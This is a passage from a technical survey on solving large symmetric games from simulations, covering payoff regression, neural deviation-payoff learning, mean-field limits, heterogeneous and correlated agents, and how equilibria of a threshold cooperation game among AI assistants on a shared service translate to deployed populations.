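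Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2015), in *Learning Payoffs in Large Symmetric Games*, describe each profile by the number of players on each strategy. They fit one payoff function per strategy using *Gaussian process regression*, which predicts the payoff in a new profile from the payoffs in similar ones. They tested it on random games with 17 to 81 players and six to eight strategies. The largest game had more than six billion profiles. They gave regression and deviation-preserving reduction the same number of noisy samples. The reduction used ten samples for each profile it needed, while regression spread its samples over more profiles.

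In games with 61 players, regression did far worse with the smallest data set (360 samples) but had lower regret with every larger one. It found better equilibria when it predicted each strategy's payoff relative to the profile's average. Wiedenbeck and Wellman suggest that this lets the regression fit the smaller differences between strategies, which determine who would gain by switching, instead of broad trends.

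A fitted function gives the payoff in any single profile, but an equilibrium search needs averages over all opponent configurations. With many players and strategies, there are too many to sum. Wiedenbeck, Yang and Wellman (2018), in *A Regression Approach for Modeling Games with Many Symmetric Players*, compare four ways of estimating the average:

- *Sampling* draws random profiles from the mixture and averages their predicted payoffs. It is correct on average, but the random variation can disrupt an equilibrium search.
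- *Point estimation* uses only the profile in which the shares of players match the mixture. It is fast, but it ignores the variation in opponents' choices.
- *Neighbour estimation* averages over profiles close to the most likely one. Its estimates jump when the most likely profile changes, which sometimes keeps the search from settling down.
- *Integration* replaces the distribution of opponents' counts with a bell curve, for which the average has a formula. The formula works only for a particular type of Gaussian process and for games with one role.

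They compared these methods on a game with 100 players and two strategies, using exact payoffs for all 101 profiles. Point estimation exaggerated the rises and falls in the deviation payoffs, while integration was extremely accurate.

The choice of profiles was important. In early tests, the predicted payoffs were accurate on average, but the equilibria were surprisingly poor. The errors were largest in profiles where only one player, or none, used a particular strategy. Most equilibria leave some strategies unused, and analysts need these profiles to test them, but a random sample contains few. Adding many more of them to the data reduced the problem.

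Wiedenbeck, Yang and Wellman then compared regression with deviation-preserving reduction on 120 random games with 33, 65 or 129 players. They chose the data and the numbers of players to suit the reduction. Regression still estimated deviation payoffs more accurately at all three sizes and in nearly every kind of game, and integration did best overall. In a test with noisy payoffs, regression with integration also found equilibria with much lower regret. For the reduction, simulating each profile up to 20 times was worthwhile, but by 100 times, simulating more profiles would have been better.

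### Learning deviation payoffs directly

In *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019) train a neural network to map a mixture directly to the deviation payoff of every strategy, instead of learning the payoffs of individual profiles. For each training example, they choose a mixture, draw a strategy for each player from it and simulate the resulting profile once. The payoffs from one run are a very noisy estimate of the deviation payoffs, but much of the noise averages out because the network learns from thousands of runs at related mixtures.

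The network only needs to be accurate near equilibria, so the procedure alternates between training and searching:

1. Simulate profiles drawn from mixtures across the whole range and train the network.
2. Use the network to search for equilibria.
3. Simulate more profiles drawn from mixtures near the candidates, and train the network again on all the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

In their tests, Sokota and colleagues used half the simulations for step 1 and the rest for ten rounds of refinement. They tested congestion games and two harder kinds whose payoffs were built from sums or products of polynomials and sine waves. They rescaled the payoffs in every game to have a standard deviation of 1.

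With 100 players, five strategies and up to 5,000 simulated profiles, the network and Gaussian process regression with integration did about equally well in congestion games, but the network had much lower regret in the harder games. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the payoffs made little difference. Even with a standard deviation of 0.5, the network found equilibria about as good as those the older method found without noise. It also worked with 10,000 players and many strategies, although early experiments suggested that performance falls much faster when there are about as many strategies as players.

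As a final check, Sokota and colleagues took mixtures with low true regret and estimated that regret from 1,000 simulations each. The estimates were accurate in congestion games but often too high in harder games, so an analyst might reject a good equilibrium.

The printed training rule has a flaw that could matter in a threshold game. Like the normalised formula of Tuyls and colleagues, it counts each strategy's payoff once per profile, however many players use that strategy. With 100 players and smooth payoffs, the effect is small, roughly the same as removing one opponent who uses the player's own strategy. But in the threshold game, defectors always earn exactly 1 more than cooperators in the same profile. A network trained this way would learn that switching to defection always gains 1, and would miss the equilibria with partial cooperation.

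In *Learning Parameterized Families of Games*, Gatchel and Wiedenbeck (2023) instead draw the opponents first and then evaluate each strategy against them, which avoids this problem. Their main contribution is a network that also takes the number of players, or another feature of the environment, as an input. In one test, a single network trained on games with 90 to 100 players was more accurate than 11 separate networks, one for each size, trained on the same data in total. The single network did better because it could learn from games of neighbouring sizes.

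This is useful when nobody knows how many agents will use a service. In one example, the equilibrium mixture changed with the number of players in ways that an analyst would have missed by studying only 50, 75 and 100 players. The refinement rounds also made estimates of regret more accurate. With about 55,000 training examples either way, saving some for mixtures near candidate equilibria gave better estimates than collecting them all at the start.

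*Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025) extends the approach to players with private information. For example, each assistant on a shared service might know how urgent its own job is. The game is symmetric before the players learn their private information.

### The infinite-population limit

As the number of players grows, the share of opponents playing each strategy becomes more predictable. *Mean-field* analysis assumes the population is infinite, so these shares equal the mixture's probabilities and one player's choice has no effect on them. The deviation payoff of strategy a is then its payoff at those shares. Point estimation makes the same approximation for a finite game.

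The approximation works well if small changes in the population have small effects on payoffs. The usual condition is that payoffs are *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that changing the shares by some amount changes any payoff by at most a constant L times that amount. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) presents this condition as a formal version of the same idea.

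With two strategies and 99 opponents, the share using either strategy has a standard deviation of at most about 0.05. The average payoff against those opponents is therefore within about 0.05L of the mean-field value, and with 9,999 opponents it is within about 0.005L. This error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of opponents.

The error shrinks faster if payoffs follow a smooth curve. Suppose each user of a shared service earns 1 − y², where y is the share of heavy users among the others. The mean-field error is then the variance of y, which is at most 0.0025 with 99 opponents. The four-player deviation-preserving reduction multiplies this variance by 33, so its error could be as large as 0.08. But the reduction only requires simulating a fixed set of profiles, while the mean-field search requires simulating a new profile for every mixture it visits if the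 analyst has no formula for the payoffs.

In the threshold game, the benefit jumps from 0 to b when half the players cooperate, so payoffs are not Lipschitz continuous. In an infinite population, no single player affects the shares, so a player always gains 1 by defecting and universal defection is the only equilibrium. With b = 20, this prediction is wrong for 100 players but correct for 256. With b = 100, it takes about 6,400 players for the prediction to be correct. The required number grows with the square of b, so no fixed number of players is enough for every b.

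Recent papers prove similar results for games that continue over time. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) shows that a mean-field equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the finite game, with regret as small as desired, if the population is large enough. The theorem does not give the population size needed for a given level of regret.

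*Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) bounds the regret of players who allow for errors in their model of the environment. If payoffs are Lipschitz continuous and the population approaches its limit at the usual rate, regret is at most a constant divided by (1−γ)²√N, where N is the number of players and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, 1/(1−γ)² is 10,000, and it would take 100 million players for √N to cancel it. The actual regret may be far lower, but the bound guarantees very little for a population of hundreds.

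Many such results concern average payoffs and allow large errors in rare cases. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (2026) proves bounds that hold in every case, but they require a stronger continuity condition. Under the usual condition, the guarantee covers only part of the population. With several groups of players, the error also depends on how sensitive payoffs are to each group, according to *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025).

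An infinite population removes the sum over opponent configurations, but finding an equilibrium among many strategies can remain intractable.

### What each method assumes

The methods differ mainly in how they represent variation in opponents' choices. The table uses the example with 100 players and four strategies.

| Method | Full-size profiles to simulate | How opponents' counts vary | When it is accurate |
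|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical reduction to 4 players | 35 | In blocks of 25, including the player's own block | A block gains from switching whenever a single player would |
| Twins reduction | 16 | All 99 opponents use the same strategy | Nearly everyone uses one strategy |
| Deviation-preserving reduction to 4 players | 80 | In blocks of 33 | Payoffs are close to linear in the counts |
| Regression on counts | Any set, usually hundreds or more | Depends on how the analyst estimates averages | Payoffs are smooth and the data include rarely used strategies |
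| Neural network on mixtures | Thousands | As in the full game, if the training examples have the right weights | There are enough data near the equilibria |
| Mean-field limit | One for each mixture, unless there is a formula | Not at all | Payoffs are smooth and there are many players |

When every player is a language model, 5,000 simulations with 100 players require running half a million agents, so a reduction may be the only practical option. Regression and neural networks are better choices when simulations take little compute. However, the evidence for them comes mostly from random games with smooth payoffs, and it provides little basis for judging how well they would model services that fail abruptly. In principle, a network that learns deviation payoffs could model a sudden failure, because even if the payoff jumps at exactly 50 cooperators, the average over 99 independent opponents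 changes gradually with the mixture.

All these approaches except the original twins method assume the game is symmetric. Ficici and colleagues started with non-identical players, sorted them into groups and represented each group by a pair of twins. Li and Wellman (2020), in *Structure Learning for Approximate Solution of Many-Player Games*, also cluster players into roles, using noisy payoff samples. Their alternative method looks for a sparse network in which each player's payoff depends on only a few others.

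## Agents that are not interchangeable or independent

Solving a game by counting how many agents choose each strategy requires agents to be interchangeable and to choose independently. Deployed AI agents may not meet one or both conditions. Some violations have little effect on the analysis, and analysts can correct for others, though the corrections have drawbacks.

### Unequal payoffs

Suppose 100 assistants share a service and their users value speed slightly differently. Let w_i(a, s) be agent i's payoff for using strategy a, where s records which opponent uses which strategy. Let v_a(c) be a symmetric payoff function that depends only on c, the number of opponents using each strategy. If these two payoffs never differ by more than δ, every ε-equilibrium of the symmetric game is an (ε + 2δ)-equilibrium of the actual game.

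The proof follows the one for noisy payoffs. Agent i's real deviation payoff, u_a^i(σ), averages w_i(a, s) over the opponents' random choices, while u_a(σ) averages v_a(c) over the same choices, so the two differ by at most δ. If σ is an ε-equilibrium of the symmetric game, then for every strategy a,

u_a^i(σ) − Σ_j σ_j u_j^i(σ) ≤ [u_a(σ) + δ] − [Σ_j σ_j u_j(σ) − δ] ≤ ε + 2δ.

Unlike noise, δ does not shrink when the analyst runs more simulations. If the payoff table also has errors of up to η, the regret can reach ε + 2δ + 2η.

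Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for games that unfold over time. They build a symmetric game by averaging over all the agents and all ways of assigning strategies to opponents, then extend it to an infinite population. An equilibrium of that game has a regret in the real game on the order of 1/√N + α + β, where N is the number of agents, α measures how differently their situations evolve, and β measures how much their rewards differ. In a simulation, an analyst can estimate a similar average by randomly assigning strategies to agents in every run. Swapping two agents and repeating the run many times gives a rough estimate of δ.

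The bound of ε + 2δ can be far larger than the actual regret. In the threshold game with 100 players and a threshold of 50, for example, b might range from 18 to 22 across users instead of being 20 for everyone. Payoffs then differ from the symmetric ones by up to 2, so the bound allows a regret of 4. In the better partly cooperative equilibrium of the symmetric game, each agent cooperates with probability 0.54 and is decisive with probability 1/20. A user with b = 22 gains 22/20 − 1 = 0.1 by cooperating rather than defecting, and a user with b = 18 gains 0.1 by defecting rather than cooperating. The mixture already chooses the better action about half the time, so nobody can gain more than about 0.05 by abandoning it. The bound is much larger because it includes payoff differences that don't depend on the user's own choice.

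Differences in payoff scale alone do not change which strategies are best. If agent i's payoff is k_i · v_a(c) + m_i, with k_i positive, every gain from switching is k_i times as large as in the symmetric game, and the exact equilibria are the same. The term m_i can depend on what the opponents do, but not on agent i's own strategy. A user whose jobs are all worth ten times as much faces the same decision as everyone else. A user who would lose a contract over a late reply faces a different decision, because b rises while the benefit of sending extra requests stays the same.

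Scale still affects approximate equilibria, because a regret of 0.01 becomes 10 for an agent with stakes a thousand times higher. It makes sense to put all agents' payoffs on a common scale before measuring δ, then convert the regret back into each agent's own units.

### The price of distinct groups

If paying and free customers have clearly different incentives, an analyst can give each group its own role. There is always an equilibrium in which everyone in the same role uses the same mixed strategy. But separate roles can greatly increase the number of profiles, because any split of one group across the strategies can occur with any split of the other. One group of fifty agents with four strategies has 23,426 profiles, and two such groups have 23,426², or about 549 million.

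The next table shows how much computation this takes for 100 agents and four strategies. The last column gives the number of simulations needed to check one candidate equilibrium, assuming payoffs between 0 and 1 and the same accuracy and confidence as before (ε = δ = 0.05 in Hoeffding's formula).

| Roles | Profiles | Runs to check one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One role of 100 | 176,851 | 4,060 |
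| One role of 99 and one single agent | 686,800 | 9,230 |
| Two roles of 50 | 549 million | 9,230 |
| Four roles of 25 | 1.2 × 10^14 | 20,700 |
| A separate role for every agent | 1.6 × 10^60 | 775,000 |

Simulating each profile of the game with two equal roles once, at one second per run, would take 17 years. In the layout that Wiedenbeck and Brinkman describe for games with several roles, the game's table would be about 35 GB. Including a single unusual agent takes much less simulation and storage, since it only multiplies the number of profiles by about four. Roles also add fewer profiles when there are few strategies. With two strategies, two roles of 50 agents have 2,601 profiles and four roles of 25 have 456,976.

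Checking a candidate equilibrium remains practical because the analyst only needs to estimate one deviation payoff per strategy and role. This favours methods that never build the full payoff table. The neural network of Sokota and colleagues takes one mixture per role as its input, so adding a second role increases the input from four numbers to eight. They report that it can handle many more roles than earlier methods.

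### Grouping agents by their payoffs

An analyst may not know in advance how to group the agents. In *Learning and Solving Many-Player Games through a Cluster-Based Representation*, Ficici, Parkes and Pfeffer infer the groups from simulated payoffs. Their main example has 100 vendors who choose between two locations. A drinks vendor benefits from having sandwich sellers nearby but loses customers to other drinks vendors, and the strength of these effects differs for every pair. Vendors selling similar products face similar incentives, even though no two vendors are exactly alike.

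The method calculates each vendor's average payoff at each location and groups vendors with similar averages. It then fits linear formulas that predict payoffs from the share of each group at each location. Finally, it represents each group with a pair of twins, as in the twins reduction. Two groups and two locations give a four-player game with only 16 combinations of strategies.

From 15 observed rounds, this method found equilibria with an average regret of 3.06. With one player per group instead of twins, the regret was 17.56, because a whole group then moves at once. When each vendor picked the location where it had earned more on average, the regret was 64.44.

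The linear formulas work poorly when payoffs jump. Ficici and colleagues also tested a game in which ten identical agents decide whether to visit a bar with room for four, five or six. A visit is worth 4 if there is room and −6 if there isn't, and staying at home is worth 0. The average regret was between 0.48 and 0.84, even though the agents were identical and so no differences between them were lost by averaging.

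Li and Wellman group agents by their deviation payoffs near a candidate equilibrium instead of by their average payoffs overall. Their K-Roles algorithm simulates profiles near the candidate, groups the agents, fits a payoff model for each group and solves the resulting game. It then repeats these steps around the new candidate. In a test with 300 agents, three strategies and three hidden roles, it soon recovered the true roles, and within a few rounds it found better solutions than the earlier clustering method did with 1,000 data points. Li and Wellman set the number of roles to three in advance, but an analyst of a real service would have to guess it. The algorithm also assumes that all agents choose from the same strategies.

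### When only some opponents matter

Suppose 100 assistants run on ten machines, ten to a machine, and heavy traffic slows down only the assistants on the same machine. Each assistant's payoff then depends on the strategy counts for its own machine, not on those for the whole service. This makes the game easier to solve, because it splits into ten identical games with ten players each. With four strategies, each of these games has only 286 profiles.

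The local game can also have different equilibria. If each machine stays fast when at least five of its ten assistants hold back, some cooperation is possible once b reaches about 3.8. An analyst who assumed a single threshold of 50 for the whole service would conclude that b had to be at least 12.5.

Analysts can estimate deviation payoffs correctly without knowing about the machines if they assign strategies to agents at random in each run. When everyone draws from the same mixture, all assignments with the same strategy counts are equally likely, so averaging over them gives the correct payoffs. Using the same assignment in every run does not give this average. For example, if the program always makes agents 1 to 50 the cooperators, it may fill five machines with cooperators and five with defectors.

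Random assignment is enough only when all agents have equivalent positions. If one agent interacts with forty others and another with two, their deviation payoffs may differ, and averaging over all agents hides the difference. A *graphical game* represents such cases as a network in which each agent's payoff depends on its own strategy and those of its neighbours. With 100 agents, four strategies and five neighbours each, there are 100 × 4^6 = 409,600 payoffs to estimate. Every run provides one observation for each agent, so if agents choose at random, about 410,000 runs give an average of 100 observations of each combination for each agent. Finding an equilibrium is harder than in a symmetric game because each agent may need its own mixture, which means solving for 300 free probabilities instead of three.

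If the network is unknown, an analyst can try to learn it from payoffs. Li and Wellman's G3L algorithm starts from the assumption that each agent's payoff depends only on its own strategy. It then adds or removes one neighbour at a time, making whichever change most improves its payoff predictions. They tested it on a voting game in which agents want to vote for their preferred party but also to agree with their neighbours. In the comparison method, agents took turns switching to their best response. Both methods used 1,000 simulated profiles.

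| Agents | Parties | True neighbours found | Regret with learned network | Regret with best responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 91% | 0.165 | 0.315 |
| 100 | 3 | 70% | 0.298 | 0.513 |
| 200 | 2 | 92% | 0.075 | 0.661 |

The algorithm found fewer of the neighbours with three parties because the researchers limited it to smaller neighbourhoods to keep the resulting game solvable.

Li and Wellman also tested versions of a 100-player game, ranging from one where everyone affects everyone to one where mainly neighbours matter. K-Roles did best near the first extreme and G3L near the second, where K-Roles was almost as good. Agents with similar surroundings can face similar incentives, so a few roles may be an adequate substitute for a map of the network.

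Sometimes the network connects strategies instead of agents. In an *action-graph game*, the payoff to a strategy depends only on how many players use that strategy and certain related ones. For example, if the strategies are data centres, each might slow down only when it or its two nearest neighbours are busy. With 100 players and six data centres, an analyst needs about a million payoffs instead of 552 million, because opponents at the other three centres can be counted together. This game is still symmetric, and Wiedenbeck and Brinkman show how to adapt their fast calculation to it.

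When payoffs are not observable, *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (2012) shows how to infer a network from the agents' actions alone, in games with up to 100 players. A link means that one agent's choice affects another's incentives, which is different from a statistical correlation between their choices.

### Finding symmetries and deciding whether to use them

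Someone who builds a simulator often knows which agents in it are interchangeable. For other games, *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* examines how hard it is to find this out. If there is a full payoff table and the strategies have the same labels for every player, a program can swap each pair of players and check whether the payoffs still match, in time polynomial in the size of the table.

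The problem is harder if the labels may differ, for example if one company's "cautious" setting does the same as another's "mode 2". Deciding whether any relabelling makes two players interchangeable is then as hard as *graph isomorphism*, the problem of whether two networks have the same shape, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. The difficulty comes from the number of strategies, so if that number is bounded, all the symmetries can again be computed in time polynomial in the size of the table.

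These results are of limited use for large empirical games, where clustering is more practical. A full table for 100 agents with four strategies each has 4^100 profiles, and finding symmetries becomes hard again for compact descriptions such as graphical games. Payoffs must also match exactly, but estimates from noisy simulations almost never do, and the paper leaves approximate symmetry to future work.

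Looking only for symmetric equilibria can also leave the players with lower payoffs. In one of the paper's examples, two players each name a colour. Each gets 10 if both name red, 12 if they match on yellow, blue or green, and nothing otherwise. Players who have no way to single out one of the last three colours can only randomise among them, which yields 4 on average, so red is their best choice. Without red, respecting the symmetry would leave them with an average of 4, while a shared habit of naming blue would give them 12.

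Copies of a language model may well have such habits. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a number. The next table shows how often two copies of the same model, or two people, gave the same answer.

| Incentive | Two copies of a model | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 14% |
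| Reward for the same answer | 72% | 31% |
| Reward for different answers | 27% | 4% |

With no incentive, pairs of different models also agreed 36% of the time, more often than people did. The models were therefore good at choosing the same answer but poor at choosing different ones, which agents sharing limited capacity often need to do. They chose different answers more often when instructed to list many answers and pick one at random.

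Agents can be this similar and still be independent. The copies ran separately, so once the question was fixed, one copy's answer did not affect another's. A model that answers "Paris" 76% of the time will agree with an independent copy of itself at least 58% of the time. The multinomial formula is correct for such agents if the mixture gives Paris a probability of 0.76.

### When agents choose alike

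Agents' choices are not independent when something they share varies between occasions and shifts all their choices in the same direction. In experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, the layout of a status report determined whether nearly all the Claude Haiku agents or almost none tried a server listed as down. If a service used each layout on half the days, an average agent would try the server about 50% of the time, but the correlation between two agents' choices across days would be 0.96.

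The threshold game shows how much this can change incentives. A player is decisive only if exactly T−1 opponents cooperate. If all opponents copy one another, either none or all P−1 of them cooperate. For any threshold strictly between 1 and P, the player is then never decisive and always gains 1 by defecting, however large b is. The four-player reduction of this game fails for a similar reason.

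Much weaker dependence can have the same effect. The next table uses 100 players, a threshold of 50 and b = 20. In every row, each opponent cooperates half the time on average, and the player does not know how a particular day will turn out.

| How the 99 opponents choose | Correlation between two opponents | Chance that exactly 49 cooperate | Gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
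| Independently | 0 | 0.080 | 0.59 |
| With a shared tendency to cooperate that varies slightly from day to day (standard deviation of 7 percentage points) | 0.02 | 0.046 | −0.08 |
| All alike on a third of days, independently on the rest | 0.33 | 0.053 | 0.06 |
| With a shared tendency that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100% | 0.33 | 0.010 | −0.80 |
| All alike every day | 1 | 0 | −1 |

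A correlation of only 0.02 is enough here to make defecting the better choice. The third and fourth rows have the same average behaviour and the same correlation, but lead to opposite decisions. An analyst therefore needs to know the distribution of the number of cooperators, which a correlation coefficient doesn't determine.

Dependence can also favour cooperation. With a threshold of 80, a player facing independent opponents who each cooperate half the time is decisive less than once in a billion games. If the opponents instead share a tendency to cooperate that can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the player is decisive in 1% of games, and cooperating is the better choice whenever b is above 100.

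### Measurements of shared errors

Most measurements of dependence between language models concern errors, not strategic choices. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

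Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm uses a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. With the language models, about 20% got none. Some of the agreement between models may be justified, because an applicant who is a poor fit should rank low at every firm.

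Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only a small part of the correlation. Kohli summarises such results by an effective number of independent votes,

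n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ),

where n is the number of models and ρ the average correlation. For the nine models it is 2.18.

The same formula describes how much the share of cooperators varies in a large group. With 99 opponents and a correlation of 0.39, the share varies as much as it would with 2.5 independent opponents. If each opponent cooperates half the time, the standard deviation of the share is 0.32, compared with 0.05 if they were independent. Adding more agents hardly reduces this variation, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6 here. Correlation between agents therefore breaks the mean-field assumption that random variation averages out in a large population.

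More recent measurements give similar figures. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so mixing families reduces the dependence but leaves most of it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten models were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Two models that differed only in their training seed had correlations between 0.36 and 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models.

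The highest figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), where the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

These numbers cannot be used directly in the threshold game, because two models that misjudge the same sentence may still make different decisions about a shared server. But they make independence a poor default assumption. Independence matters especially for shared resources. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), earlier work found that simple adaptive agents can keep the use of a limited resource near its capacity if their strategies are diverse and uncorrelated. In the paper's own tests, language-model agents coordinated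 no better than humans or simple baselines.

### Repairing the calculation

If the shared cause is known, the repair is straightforward. Let p_θ be the probability of situation θ, such as a particular page layout, and σ^θ the mixture that agents use in it. Within each situation the agents choose independently, so the usual formula applies, and the overall deviation payoff is

u_a = Σ_θ p_θ · u_a(σ^θ).

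With 20 situations, this takes 20 times as much computation but no extra simulations, provided payoffs depend only on the counts. It applies when an agent cannot tell which situation it is in. If the agent can tell, it can respond to each situation separately, so the analyst has to test for equilibrium in every one.

If the strategies are complete packages of model, instructions and tools, another solution is to run all the agents in the same simulated situation. If many agents then misread a status page together, the measured payoffs v_a(c) already include the effect, and the multinomial weights only have to describe which packages the agents use. This does not require more profiles, but the runs must cover many different situations, because a hundred agents reading the same page provide much less evidence than a hundred reading different pages.

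The weights are still wrong if users change packages together, for example because a provider updates a default setting. It may then be better to treat the provider as a player. If one provider controls 40 of 100 assistants and the other 60 users choose for themselves, the game has one role with 60 players and another with one player. With four strategies, it has 158,844 profiles, slightly fewer than the original. The analyst must then decide what the provider wants, which may differ from what its users want.

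Some equilibrium concepts, such as correlated equilibrium, allow players' choices to be linked. *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I* (2013) develops a version of correlated equilibrium for interchangeable players, based on symmetric two-player games. This version requires that the same pattern of dependence could extend to any number of players.

The hardest case is a shared cause that nobody has identified. An analyst can at least detect it by running the same group in many situations and checking how much the number of cooperators varies. If 100 independent agents each cooperate half the time, the standard deviation is 5. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is 0.1, it is 16.5, so even moderate dependence is easy to see in a large group. Measuring the effect on incentives takes more data. Estimating a 5% chance of being decisive with a standard error of one percentage point requires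 about 475 situations, or 47,500 agent runs. Even then, the estimate covers only causes that varied during the test. If every run used the same model version, the data can't show what happens when an update changes all the agents at once.

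## What an equilibrium says about a deployed population

Suppose an analyst solves a game between 100 assistants on a shared service and finds an equilibrium in which each holds back its requests with probability 0.54. It is tempting to predict that about 54% of the assistants on the real service will hold back. But an equilibrium only means that no player would gain by switching strategy alone. The prediction also assumes that

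- the probabilities in the mixture correspond to shares of the real population,
- the population moves towards an equilibrium, and towards this one if there are several,
- nobody deploys a better strategy that the analyst left out, and
- agents behave the same way, and earn the same payoffs, in deployment as in the simulation.

### Probabilities and population shares

A cooperation probability of 0.54 could mean that every assistant cooperates with probability 0.54, or that 54% of assistants always cooperate and the rest always defect. In equilibrium searches, a mixture usually means one randomised strategy that everyone uses. Wellman and colleagues explain that in evolutionary game theory it more often means the shares of an infinite population that play each strategy.

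Both readings give the same payoffs if the service's users at any moment are a random sample from a much larger population. If 54% of a million assistants always cooperate and a random 100 of them are active in a given minute, the number of cooperators varies from minute to minute just as it would if each assistant cooperated with probability 0.54.

The readings differ if the same 100 assistants always share the service. Take the threshold game with T = 50 and b = 20, where each defector keeps 1 on top of any shared benefit. In the better symmetric equilibrium, each assistant cooperates with probability about 0.54. But a fixed split in which exactly 54 assistants always cooperate is not an equilibrium. The group has four more cooperators than it needs, so each cooperator would gain 1 by defecting, and this remains true until only 50 cooperators are left.

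In one intermediate case, the population has 200 assistants, half of them cooperators, and 100 are active at a time. The number of cooperators among an assistant's 99 opponents then has a standard deviation of about 3.5 instead of 5. The assistant's highest chance of being decisive rises from 0.08 to 0.11, and the smallest benefit that can sustain some cooperation falls from about 12.5 to about 9.

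Wellman and colleagues illustrate the effect of population size with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who both cooperate get 3 each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a population of six has three cooperators and three defectors, and players meet in random pairs. Two of a cooperator's five possible partners are cooperators, so its average payoff is 2/5 × 3 = 1.2. A defector's possible partners are three cooperators and two defectors, so its average payoff is 3/5 × 5 + 2/5 × 1 = 3.4.

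| Population, half of it cooperating | Payoff to a cooperator | Payoff to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 3.22 |
| Infinite | 1.5 | 3 |

The payoffs in small populations differ because players never meet themselves, so a cooperator faces slightly fewer cooperators than a defector does. For the same reason, the gap between the two payoffs differs from what a player would gain by switching. In the population of six, defectors earn 2.2 more than cooperators. A cooperator who switched would still have two cooperators and three defectors as possible partners and would earn 2.6, a gain of only 1.4.

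In the threshold game, this difference can reverse the direction a population moves. Players on the same service share an outcome, so defectors earn exactly 1 more than cooperators. Users who copy the most successful assistants on their own service will therefore keep switching to defection, even when each of them would be better off cooperating. If they instead compare average payoffs across many random groups, cooperators earn more when their share of the population is between about 0.45 and 0.54, because a group with one more cooperator is more likely to succeed.

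### The case for symmetric equilibria

Wiedenbeck and Brinkman follow a 2004 paper by Cheng and colleagues in preferring symmetric equilibria. One reason is that a symmetric equilibrium is guaranteed to exist. They also argue that an equilibrium explains more if it reflects the symmetry of the game. If nothing distinguishes two assistants, anyone who predicts that one will cooperate and the other will defect has to explain which will do which.

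But looking only for symmetric equilibria can lead to a very pessimistic prediction. In the threshold game with four players, a threshold of two and b = 2, the only symmetric equilibrium is for everyone to defect, and each player earns 1. Any player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, so no equilibrium can give a player less.

As in the version with 64 players, every profile that exactly meets the threshold is also an equilibrium, in which cooperators earn 2 and defectors 3. There are six such profiles, one for each pair of cooperators. Each has a total payoff of 10, the highest possible, compared with 4 under universal defection. No symmetric mixture does as well, even one that is not an equilibrium. In the best one, each player cooperates with a probability of about 0.77, and the average payoff is 2.15, compared with 2.5 in the six profiles.

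Real agents can coordinate on which two cooperate if they can be told apart. For example, the operator could publish a random ranking of the four assistants each day, and every assistant could follow the rule "cooperate if ranked first or second". No assistant would gain by breaking the rule, and the average payoff would be 2.5. Since all four use the same rule, this is a symmetric equilibrium of a game with a larger set of strategies. An analyst who considered only "always cooperate" and "always defect" would miss it.

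### Choosing among several equilibria

Many games have more than one symmetric equilibrium. In one 100-player game, Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's two search methods together found 11. Regret is zero or close to zero at all of them, so it does not help to choose among them.

Checking which equilibria would survive a small disturbance can narrow the choice. A strategy or mixture is *evolutionarily stable* if a small group of newcomers using anything else would earn less than the existing population. In the threshold game with 100 players and b = 20, this test rules out the equilibrium with a cooperation probability of about 0.45, which is a tipping point.

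That leaves universal defection and the equilibrium at about 54% cooperation, and which one a population reaches depends on where it starts. If users gradually switch to whichever strategy has earned more across random groups, a population that starts with 50% cooperators ends near 54%, while one that starts with 40% ends in universal defection, even though everyone would be much better off at the 54% equilibrium. The assistants' default settings at launch could therefore matter more than anything in the payoff table.

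Another approach is to model how players adapt and make mistakes, then calculate how much time the population spends in each state. Suppose the players in the four-player game with b = 2 revise their choices one at a time, in random order. Each chooses the action that gives the higher payoff given what the other three are doing, but occasionally picks the wrong one. Without mistakes, universal defection would last forever, and so would any profile with two cooperators.

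If one player cooperates by mistake during universal defection, any of the three defectors would gain by cooperating too, while the lone cooperator would gain by switching back to defection. The next player to revise is a defector with probability 3/4, so the group usually ends up with two cooperators. From there, it can return to universal defection only if one cooperator defects by mistake and the other is the next to revise. A cooperator is up for revision half the time, and the other cooperator is next with probability 1/4, which gives a combined probability of 1/8. The group is therefore six times as likely to leave universal defection as to return to it. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time spent with exactly two cooperators approaches 6/7.

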